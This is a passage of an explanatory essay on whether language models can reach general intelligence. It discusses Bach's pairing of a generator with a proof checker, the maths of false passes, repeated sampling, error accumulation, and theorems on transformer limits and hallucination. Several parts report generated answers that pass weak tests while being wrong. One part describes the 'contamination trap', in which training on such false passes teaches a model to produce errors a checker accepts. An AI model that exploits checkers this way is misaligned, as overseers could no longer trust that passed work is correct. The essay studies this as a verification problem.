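|---|---|---|
| Consistency with axioms | A solver that looks for contradictions | "Napoleon died in 1822", if nothing in the core gives the real date |
| Proof | A formal statement, a search for proofs and a checker such as Lean | A correct proof of a mistranslated statement |
| Known source | A record of where each claim came from | An error in a trusted book |
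| Experiment | Instruments or runnable code, and the ability to act | A fluke or a faulty instrument |
| Weight of evidence | Probabilities and a rule for revising them | A false belief that the available evidence happens to favor |

Consistency is the weakest test, since a well-plotted novel would pass it. Proof is the strongest, but it works only for claims that follow from axioms the system already accepts, so logic alone can't establish an empirical fact, such as that aspirin thins the blood.

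Keeping track of sources is more like bookkeeping than logic. An LLM's weights are a poor record of sources, because training merges the contributions of millions of documents into the same numbers and leaves no list of which document supported which claim. A database or a search tool can keep such a list. As for experiments, Bach said on The Jim Rutt Show that systems must be coupled to reality so that they can test it. He thought that if they could also learn from their own thoughts, they could "grow as intelligent minds".

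Weighing evidence fits the loop least well, because it gives degrees of confidence and the loop requires a decision to keep or discard. In mathematics, the system never has to remove anything from the core if the axioms and the checker are sound. With beliefs about medicine or history, it would sometimes have to, because new evidence can undermine a belief that passed every earlier test, along with whatever the system had built on it. A design with Lean as its only tester would cover proof and part of consistency, leaving the rest of Bach's list to other components.

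### How strongly does Bach believe in it?

Bach leaves open whether language models can reach general intelligence without a prover. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he didn't know, but saw no reason to believe they would necessarily hit a barrier. A workshop he organized in Monterey in 2022 partly shaped this view. Some participants brought long lists of what current AI lacked. People from OpenAI and its circle replied that more training would solve each of these problems, and by Bach's account no counterargument held up. He complained on The Jim Rutt Show that many critics of AI argue as if they had stopped learning in 2003.

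In the same conversation, though, he said it seemed clear that the current approach was insufficient or incomplete. The two remarks are compatible if today's models lack something that more training, or small changes to the training, might supply. He kept to the cautious position in 2024, when he said on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that there was no proof that transformers were not enough. The Recursive's *Joscha Bach on Avoiding the Dot-Com Trap in the Age of AI* reports that he gave much the same answer at a conference in Vienna in 2025.

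He also doesn't insist that the tester be symbolic. He suggested that the larger system around a language model could consist of other language models, or of parts that a language model had built. Le Duc and Liberti (2025) describe such a protocol, in which some instances of GPT-5 acted as provers and others as verifiers. If every part is a neural network, someone who expects scaling to suffice can fairly call the whole system deep learning. Whether one network can reliably catch another's mistakes is a separate question.

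Bach still expects AGI to use a different algorithm from the transformer, mainly because people become coherent thinkers after seeing a tiny fraction of the data that an LLM needs. He calls LLMs "ugly and brutalist" and compares them to chess programs that win by brute force. He suspects that a more efficient "master algorithm" exists, but allows that a transformer might learn it, since a network trained long enough to reproduce a person's behavior may have to reproduce the structure that causes it.

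A prover would not fill all the gaps Bach sees in deep learning. In *Joscha Bach on artificial general intelligence and deep learning*, Verschure summarizes him as saying that deep learning has not yet solved grounding (connecting symbols to what they stand for), abduction (coming up with explanations) or epistemic autonomy (working out for oneself what to believe). A proof checker such as Lean might help with epistemic autonomy, but it would not help with grounding, because it can check a proof without connecting the symbols to what they stand for.

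Bach proposes a design and does not argue that the alternatives are impossible. He suggests that a tester is useful but leaves open whether it is needed, so an LLM that became generally intelligent without one would not prove him wrong. If developers got better results by spending the same effort on training the generator, that would count against the design. Bach advised against applying so much reinforcement learning that a model gives only one possible answer, and preferred to make the model one component of a larger system. Since then, developers have made heavy use of reinforcement learning with automatic graders, which moves the test into the training.

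### Where does the idea come from?

AI researchers of the 1960s called this approach generate-and-test. DENDRAL, a program begun at Stanford in 1965, worked out the structure of organic molecules. It generated possible structures, predicted the mass spectrometer measurements each would produce, and compared the predictions with the real measurements. Its developers put much of their effort into rules that stopped it from generating hopeless candidates. This is the opposite of raising the temperature, and it made sense then because each test used scarce computing power.

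The idea is close to Karl Popper's philosophy of science. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper argued that science grows when people make guesses and then try hard to refute them. He preferred bold guesses, which are improbable given what people already know, and a high temperature produces plenty of those. But he denied that passing tests ever proves a theory, so a Popperian core would contain only claims that nobody had yet refuted.

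The psychologist Donald Campbell came closest to describing the whole loop in 1960, with a theory of creative thought that he called blind variation and selective retention. Campbell said that a mind needs a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them and a way to preserve the ones it selects. In Bach's proposal, temperature produces the variations, the prover selects among them and the core preserves the results. By "blind" Campbell meant that the thinker can't tell in advance which variation will succeed. A language model is only partly blind, because training makes it more likely to produce plausible ideas. Without that training, the viable share of its output would be far below 10%, since random letters almost never spell out a theorem.

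DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2020, turned much of this into working software. While "awake", it uses a neural network to guide a search for short programs that solve given problems, and it tests each program by running it. During one phase of "sleep", it looks for pieces that its successful programs share and adds them to a library, which makes later programs shorter and easier to find. During another, it "dreams" by making up random programs from the library, running them, and training the network to recover each program from its output. These dreams need no filter because DreamCoder writes each program before computing its output, so it already has a correct answer to learn from.

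### Szegedy's route through mathematics

Christian Szegedy, then at Google, made the more ambitious argument in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a system that learned to do autoformalization well would also learn to reason in general. Autoformalization means automatically translating the mathematics in papers and textbooks into a formal language that a program can check.

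He starts from the view that mathematics is the purest form of reasoning and that its methods apply far beyond the subject, above all in software. Mathematics is also convenient for training because a proof checker can grade any number of attempts with very little compute and no human help.

But a system needs theorems to prove. A Go program that plays against itself always has an opponent of the right strength, so its problems get harder as it improves. Mathematics has no such opponent, and randomly generated theorems are mostly dull. Bach's loop doesn't solve this problem, because a prover can't distinguish interesting truths from trivial ones. Szegedy proposes taking problems from the enormous amount of mathematics that people have written. Only a small part of it is in formal languages, so the system must learn to read the rest.

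He proposed training a translator and a prover together. The translator suggests formal versions of a statement from a paper, and the prover tries to prove them. Successful attempts become training material for both. As the two improve, the translator gives the prover more problems and gets more feedback from it. He would use the checker mainly to train the networks, whereas Bach would use it to filter ideas while the system is thinking.

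A translation can be provable and still be wrong. "There are infinitely many primes" might be translated as "for every number there is a larger number". That is true and very easy to prove, so a system that rewarded provability alone would encourage the mistake. Comparing several translations, or checking how the statement is used elsewhere in the paper, would catch some of these errors.

The proposal's weakest step is from mathematics to general intelligence. Szegedy argues in detail for general-purpose reasoning within mathematics and computer science, where people can say exactly what they want proved. Outside those fields, easy and exact feedback is no longer available, because nobody can write a formal specification for, say, whether an apology was sincere. A model can also be much better at mathematics than at other tasks, as GPT-5 was. Some of the reasoning a network learns from proofs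 may well carry over to law or medicine, but Lean can't check whether it has.

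## How much does a checker add to an unreliable generator?

A checker can turn a model that is usually wrong into a system that is usually right, provided it lets very few wrong answers through. The less often the model is right, the fewer wrong answers the checker can let through. This holds for Joscha Bach's pairing of a dreaming model with a prover, and for systems that developers already use.

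### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose a share *p* of a model's proposals is right and each try is independent of the others. All *k* tries are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p* is 10%, the viable share in Bach's proposal, 22 tries give a 90% chance of at least one right answer. If *p* is 0.1%, reaching the same chance takes about 2,300 tries. Computers can often run that many, so a low *p* alone does not make a generator useless.

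But the system also has to recognize the right answer when it comes up. Suppose the checker passes every right answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones, called the false-pass rate. Then:

chance that an accepted answer is right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 proposals, and a checker accepts every right one and 5% of the wrong ones. If 10% of the proposals are right, the checker accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted answers are right. If 0.1% are right, it accepts one right answer and about 50 wrong ones, so 2% of the accepted answers are right.

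| Share of proposals that are right | Tries for a 90% chance of a right one | Accepted answers that are right, f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 22 | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 230 | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | about 2,300 | 2% | 9% | 50% |

More tries do not improve these percentages. In the table's worst case, the system accepts an answer after about 20 tries on average, but the first right answer takes about 1,000.

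The less often the generator is right, the smaller the share of wrong answers the checker can pass. For nine in ten accepted answers to be right, the checker can pass about one wrong answer in 80 if *p* is 10%, but only one in 9,000 if *p* is 0.1%. With a sound checker, *f* is zero, so every accepted answer is right and a low *p* only adds computing time. This is the best reason to use a proof checker such as Lean instead of some other tester. But if the question was mistranslated, even a valid proof is a false pass for the system as a whole.

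### Repeated sampling in practice

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was right. The experiment separates producing a right answer from picking it out from the other attempts, though the models are now old and their scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform.

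Extra attempts helped a lot where a program could check the answers. One test used real bug reports from software projects, whose own test suites show whether a fix works. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Making more attempts could also be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

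No automatic checker was available for MATH, a set of mathematics word problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the right answers by taking the most common one, using a second network to score them, or combining the two. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 improved the share of problems answered correctly by at most 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5% to 41.4%. A vote cannot find a right answer that turns up five times in 10,000. This matters for Bach's proposal because the model rarely produces an original idea, so the idea would be lost in a vote.

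The coverage figures on MATH probably overstate the smallest models' ability, because an attempt counted as correct if its final answer matched. Coverage for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, and some of those answers may well have been lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's correct solutions to easier, grade-school problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%, but we can't infer from this how often a much weaker model's reasoning is valid.

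The automatic checkers made mistakes too. For 11.3% of the bug reports, the tests gave different results when run repeatedly on the same code. For 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, the tests rejected solutions known to be correct.

### What do false passes do?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the harm done by wrong answers that pass a checker. They used two collections of short programming exercises, each exercise with a few tests. They accepted or rejected programs using these original tests, then checked whether the programs worked using far more thorough tests that other researchers had written later. One exercise asked for a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote one that also dropped the decimal part of each number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole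 numbers.

Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For some weak models, even the accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could close the gap.

Retrying can even make accepted answers less reliable, because exercises differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues show this with a simple model, using values from Llama 3.1 8B's results. About 58% of the exercises are easy, and Llama gets 87% of its attempts at them right, compared with 13% for the hard ones. The tests pass a quarter of the wrong programs. A program accepted on the first attempt is then right 84% of the time. If the tests reject the first attempt, the exercise is probably hard, so a program accepted on the second attempt is right only 58% of the time, and one accepted on the third only 42%. If a wrong program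 does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should give up after two attempts, even if computing is free.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. The more attempts a problem needed before the checker accepted one, the more often human experts judged the accepted solution to be wrong. LLM judges that graded the same solutions underestimated how many were wrong.

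The formula for *k* tries also overestimates how many problems a model will solve when some are harder than others. Iyengar (2026) reanalyzed the data from *Large Language Monkeys* in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets a MATH problem right on 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten attempts each. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

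Checkers' mistakes are also correlated. Iyengar found that at least six of eight LLM judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to another set of MATH problems. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of relying on one made almost no difference on those problems, but it added up to 4.8 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions. A checker can also do harm by rejecting right answers. When a coding agent had a single attempt at each bug, filtering its fixes through an LLM checker lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

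Iyengar found that the false-pass rate depends on the generator, which fits the simple formula less well than Iyengar's other findings do. In one of the collections that Stroebl and colleagues used, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The two studies divide by different totals, so this result doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues' result, though it appears to. GPT-4o writes fewer wrong programs, and its errors are subtler. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its accepted programs are right. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 88%.

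This is mildly encouraging for Bach's design, since a checker should easily reject much of a high-temperature model's nonsense. But it gives developers less reason to expect a fixed set of tests to keep working as their models improve.

### Checking one step at a time

Checking helps most when a system can do it during a long argument instead of at the end. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It gets all 50 right with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A system that can check only finished proofs must generate about 194 of them on average to get a correct one, or about 9,700 steps. A system that can check each step and retry until it passes needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.9 tries per step, or about 56 for the whole proof.

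That calculation assumes a sound checker. If the checker passes 5% of wrong steps, a finished 50-step proof is right 76% of the time, and a 1,000-step proof only 0.4% of the time. The calculation also assumes that every correct step is useful. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof, and then the system has to go back and try another approach. A real search can therefore take far more than 56 tries.

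### Do errors accumulate in language models?

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs uses the same arithmetic without the checker. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024, he says that every token (a word or part of a word) that an LLM writes has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If that chance is *e* and the answer has *n* tokens:

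chance that the whole answer is right = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of error, the chance of an answer with no errors is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun said that treating the errors as independent was "a very strong assumption", but he has kept to his conclusion. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes him in September 2025 as saying that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", meaning models that write one token after another.

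Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired.

The last of these assumptions, that a model never recovers from an error, is the easiest to doubt. A model that writes 37 × 43 = 1,581 can multiply again two lines later and correct the answer to 1,591. The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised this objection early on, in the discussion of the online post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*. Even a modest ability to repair errors greatly changes the result. Suppose a model on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and a model off track has a 10% chance of recovering at each token. In the long run it will be on track about 91% of the time, however long the text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language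 Models* (2026) formalizes the accumulation argument, but it assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which is the point in dispute.

The error rate is probably not constant either. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens are easy to predict from nearby text and that serious errors happen at a few key ones, such as a factual claim or a "not". They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If only those can go wrong, a 1,000-token answer has 90 risky tokens, and an error rate of 1% at each gives a 40% chance of success instead of 0.004%. The chance of success still falls exponentially with length, but more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid exponential decay by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. This is plausible for some tasks, but they have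 not measured it.

Evidence suggests that an LLM's mistakes make further mistakes more likely, whereas LeCun's formula treats errors as independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before each answer reduced it. Sinha and colleagues also point out that small improvements in accuracy let a model complete much longer tasks. By LeCun's formula, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing 693.

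A similar argument concerns AI agents, which work through long tasks such as writing software. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a person. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with the length of the task, and tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why the data cannot show whether it does. Agents that are still on track after three hours tend to be working on easier tasks, so the average failure rate would fall even if the rate stayed constant within every task.

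The clearest evidence that errors need not accumulate comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had to write out the whole solution and failed beyond five or six disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues asked a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for one move at a time, showing it only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each move, their program discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle with every move correct.

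If a model is right with probability *p* and its wrong answers all agree, which is the worst case, a lead of *k* votes picks the right move with probability:

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

With *p* at 99.9% and a required lead of three votes, the chance of making every move correctly is about 99.9%. Without voting, it is effectively zero. The errors were not fully independent, since one move took 18 rounds of voting, but they were independent enough for voting to work.

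This was an easy case in some ways. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Still, it used no proof checker. LeCun's formula accurately describes a system that cannot notice its mistakes, and such a system will fail at long tasks. The formula supports adding error correction, but voting or having the model recheck its answer may be enough, depending on the task.

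### What can filtering not do?

A checker can only select from what the generator produces. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, making 10,000 attempts at each programming-contest problem raised the share that Gemma-2B solved at least once from 0.02% to 7.1%. The eight Pythia models solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts, so even a perfect checker could not have helped them. They may have failed because they had seen less code in training. In principle, a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write the right one, but if that probability is one in a trillion, the model needs 2.3 trillion tries for a 90% chance of writing it.

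Training a generator on its accepted answers changes this, because it raises *p*. Suppose a proof needs two unusual ideas, each of which a model produces once in 1,000 tries. It will produce both together about once in a million tries. If some easier problems need only the first idea, the system can solve those in a few thousand tries and train on the solutions. If the first idea then comes up one time in ten, the harder proof takes about 10,000 tries. But the process needs some accepted answers to start from, and the Pythia models would have had none to train on.

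False passes do more damage in this loop than in a simple filter. With *p* at 0.1% and a false-pass rate of 5%, 98% of the accepted answers would be wrong, and training on them would teach the model to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. *NOVA* (2026) calls a gradual version of this the "contamination trap". As a system uses up the discoveries within its reach, correct new results become rarer, while false passes continue at the same rate. Eventually most of what the system adds is wrong, and training on it produces more such errors. Mixing in trusted data limits the drift but leaves the false results in the store. A sound checker avoids the trap as long as the system also states its problems correctly, so formal mathematics is one of the few subjects in which this loop can run for long without filling up with errors.

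## Do any theorems settle the question?

Several theorems establish limits on what neural networks can do. None of them proves that deep learning cannot lead to AGI, though critics sometimes cite them as if they did. The theorems are sound, but some assume conditions that today's models don't have to meet, such as answering immediately, and most of the others apply equally to a network joined to a proof system.

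### What can a network compute?

The universal approximation theorem, which dates from the late 1980s, gives weak support to the view that scaling up deep learning is enough. Under the theorem, a network with a single hidden layer can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, if the layer has enough units. One such function turns the brightness of every pixel in a photograph into a probability that it shows a cat. The theorem does not establish how many units this takes, whether training would find the right weights, or what the network does outside the region. The support is weak because a large enough look-up table has much the same power.

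The best-known limit, which Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), is that transformers that answer at once can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and "majority" gates can solve within certain size limits (a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1). The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input (like n² or n³, not 2ⁿ). The circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, must stay the same for inputs of any length. A transformer fits this description because it has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the words in parallel. The proof also assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

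Many tasks, including multiplying and sorting, can be done at fixed depth. The difficulty comes with long chains of steps in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose someone hides a coin under one of five cups and keeps swapping the cups. Computer scientists believe that following the coin through any number of swaps is outside TC0. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on a similar task, combining a series of rearrangements of five objects. Those that had to answer at once usually scored about 20%, no better than guessing.

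This limit depends on an unproven assumption about TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of all problems a program can solve in polynomial time. The limit also applies only to sufficiently long questions. A network can follow the cups by combining neighboring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use a construction of this type, in which the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If each round of combining took one layer, 20 layers could handle about a million swaps. If TC0 is in fact smaller, the theorem rules out a single network that is right at every length, which no person could manage either.

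A chain of thought removes the limit on depth, because all the layers run again for every token the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for a question of n tokens:

| Length of the chain of thought | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Slightly more at most |
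| Proportional to n | Also any process with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof of the last line shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer works out what is on the tape at the current position by adding up all the earlier moves, finding the last time the machine was in the same place, and reading what it wrote there.

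It has been known since 2002 that an algorithm can decide whether a number is prime in polynomial time. So in principle some transformer can do this for numbers of any length, provided it can write enough intermediate text. Nobody knows whether any transformer can do it without intermediate text.

Merrill and Sabharwal used a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer picks out relevant earlier text. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to the form real models use, proving that these transformers can carry out any computation with an unlimited chain of thought. Their construction, however, needs exponentially more steps than the original computation. Brösamle and Eckstein avoid this slowdown by letting the network grow slowly as the computation gets longer. By their calculation, ordinary 16-bit numbers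 are precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

Long chains of thought still cause trouble in practice. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a standard search procedure. Models that regularly replaced their chain of thought with a short summary solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the whole chain failed once it passed a certain length, though making them bigger helped.

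Adding a proof checker does not enlarge the class of problems that a network with a chain of thought can solve in polynomial time. Checking a fully written-out proof takes polynomial time, so some transformer could do it in its chain of thought. A dedicated checker such as Lean would be far more efficient and reliable, so it is useful but not necessary. If TC0 is smaller than P, these theorems do count against one version of the claim that deep learning is enough, in which the network must answer without a chain of thought.

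### What can training find?

A network may be able to represent a solution that training never finds. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Some settings of a transformer's weights compute parity correctly, but transformers that answer without intermediate steps consistently fail to learn it.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. Changing any digit of a string changes its parity. They proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly computes something less sensitive. For long inputs, many strings keep the same answer whichever single digit changes. The weights that compute parity for all long strings take up zero volume in the space of possible weights, so a random starting point will miss them.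 The theorem does not cover how training changes the weights, though in their experiments the bias persisted after training. It also rules out random weights that report the first digit of an arbitrarily long string, which suggests that it is a poor guide to what models can learn at ordinary lengths.

A chain of thought makes parity easy. After each digit, the model writes whether the count so far is odd or even, so each step depends only on the previous result and the current digit. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, calculated a ceiling on the error a trained model would make on new strings. The ceiling rises in proportion to the string's length with a chain of thought and exponentially without one. This fits what happens in practice, but a high ceiling doesn't prove that the error itself is high. The calculation also assumes an idealized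 form of training that favors small weights and solutions that change little when the weights are slightly altered.

The best theoretical example for hybrids is a harder version of parity, in which only the digits in a secret selection of positions count. With 100 positions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, or about 10³⁰. Ordinary training works by small improvements, but none are available here, because a selection with just one position wrong predicts the answers no better than a coin toss. Yet *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) points out that Gaussian elimination, a short symbolic procedure taught in school for solving simultaneous equations, can quickly find the selection from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of positions.

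But the procedure is fragile, since a few wrong answers among the examples can make the equations contradict one another. The paper also proves that a transformer can learn the task efficiently if its training includes the intermediate steps. And an LLM that has read an algebra textbook can find the selection without adjusting its weights, by carrying out Gaussian elimination in its notes or calling a program that does.

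*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses parity to prove that any network of even modest size can represent some function that gradient descent cannot learn in a reasonable number of steps. This result concerns only the worst case, and most functions may still be easy to learn. The proof also covers only training that uses all the data at every step, whereas developers nearly always use small random batches.

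In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues prove a theorem about learning to imitate human behavior. They imagine an engineer who has ideal data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method. The engineer only has to find a program, below a given size, that behaves like a person somewhat more often than chance would. They prove that no method can do this in polynomial time for every possible source of data, unless fast randomized algorithms exist for all the problems in NP, which are problems whose solutions are easy to check. Nearly all computer scientists think that some of these problems have no fast algorithm. The proof shows that a fast learner could also distinguish data that some short program explains perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance, which is already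 known to be hard.

Michael Guerzhoy replied later in 2024 that the proof allows the data to follow any distribution, including one built to hide a hard puzzle. Human behavior is one particular source of data, and the proof gives no reason to think it is among the hard ones. Guerzhoy added that a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in tendencies of a particular learning method.

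Guerzhoy's reply seems to refute the strong reading of the theorem. Since the proof uses no facts about people, the same reasoning would show that learning to recognize handwritten digits is intractable, yet networks were doing it well by the 1990s. Van Rooij and her colleagues could fairly answer that nobody has proved that human behavior is learnable, either. But even if the theorem held for human behavior, it would not help advocates of hybrids, because it covers every method of learning from data, including methods that learn symbolic rules or test their guesses in Lean. Developers could avoid this limit only by supplying the knowledge themselves, as the Cyc project tried to do.

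### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, answer yes, using a method of proof called diagonalization. A program can list all models that run in polynomial time, which include every existing LLM, and it can also list all questions. Here are the first three of each, with made-up answers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
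| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Constructed truth | no | no | yes |

The bottom row reverses the answers on the diagonal. Model A is therefore wrong about question 1, model B about question 2, and so on down the list. A refinement of the argument makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions. Bigger models and better training don't help, because the improved models are also on the list.

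Xu and colleagues construct the "truth" in this proof from the models' own answers, specifically to make those answers wrong, rather than from facts about the world. They prove that any model that learns from examples will be wrong under at least one possible truth.

They say that the theorem does not apply to a model that uses outside knowledge or symbolic tools, since these can supply information about the truth beyond the training examples. A search engine or a database can do this, but it is less clear that a proof checker can, because its rules are the same whatever the truth is. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, define a language model as any program that turns text into text, which includes an LLM joined to Lean. They prove that for some possible truth, every such program is wrong infinitely often.

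As their title suggests, Suzuki and colleagues don't think this matters much. A model that was wrong about every question longer than a billion characters would be wrong infinitely often, and no user would notice. They prove that with enough good data, and some knowledge of how long the questions tend to be, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as desired. But the theorem assumes nothing about how the answers to different questions are related, so in the worst case the model would have to see most of the questions people are likely to ask.

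Statistical arguments are more informative about real models. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, cited by Xu and colleagues, proved that a calibrated model, whose probabilities match actual frequencies, must produce some false statements even if its training data contain none. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once. By a standard statistical rule, there is about a 20% chance that the next birthday from the same source will not be in the training data. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to unseen birthdays. The training data don't show which of these are right, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. The argument applies to arbitrary facts like birthdays, but not to sums, which a model can calculate.

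In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues linked writing false statements to failing to recognize them. Their test mixes equal numbers of valid statements and random errors, and the task is to say which are which. Apart from two corrections:

share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of test statements misjudged

Anyone can turn a generator into a judge by accepting only the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. A generator that seldom produced errors would make a good judge. So if the best available judge is wrong 10% of the time, at least about 20% of the generator's statements will be false. Two corrections lower this minimum. The first is small when the model is well calibrated, and the second is small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. For yes-or-no questions, the second correction is so large that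 the result gives no useful limit.

These statistical theorems describe a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers can train it further to say "I don't know", and then the 20% of its probability that would have gone to invented birthdays can go to that answer instead. Kalai and colleagues therefore deny that hallucinations are inevitable. Their example is a system that uses a stored list of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It is never wrong, but few people would find it useful.

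"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes much of the problem to tests that give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing never lowers a model's score. If tests deducted nine points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 90% sure.

Xu and colleagues are less optimistic about abstaining. They argue that however many questions a model refuses, once it answers one that was not in its training data, there is a possible truth that makes the answer wrong. Their argument again depends on being free to choose the truth. The truths of arithmetic are fixed, so a gated system can avoid false answers to formal questions by abstaining whenever Lean has not accepted a proof.

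No axioms imply a person's birthday, so a system asked for one needs access to a source, such as a database, or the option of declining to answer. The hallucination theorems are good arguments for providing both, but they support adding a proof system only where proof is possible.

### What follows from Gödel's theorem?

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent formal system includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, there are statements it can neither prove nor refute. The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued from this that people can do something machines cannot. For any such system, a logician can construct a sentence that amounts to "This system cannot prove this sentence". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, which is therefore true. Lucas and Penrose concluded that because we can see that the sentence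 is true and the system can't prove it, our minds are not systems of this type.

The usual reply is that we know only that if the system is consistent, the sentence is true, and the system can prove that much itself. People generally cannot tell whether a complicated set of axioms is consistent. And if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would rule out every computer program, including an LLM with a prover attached.

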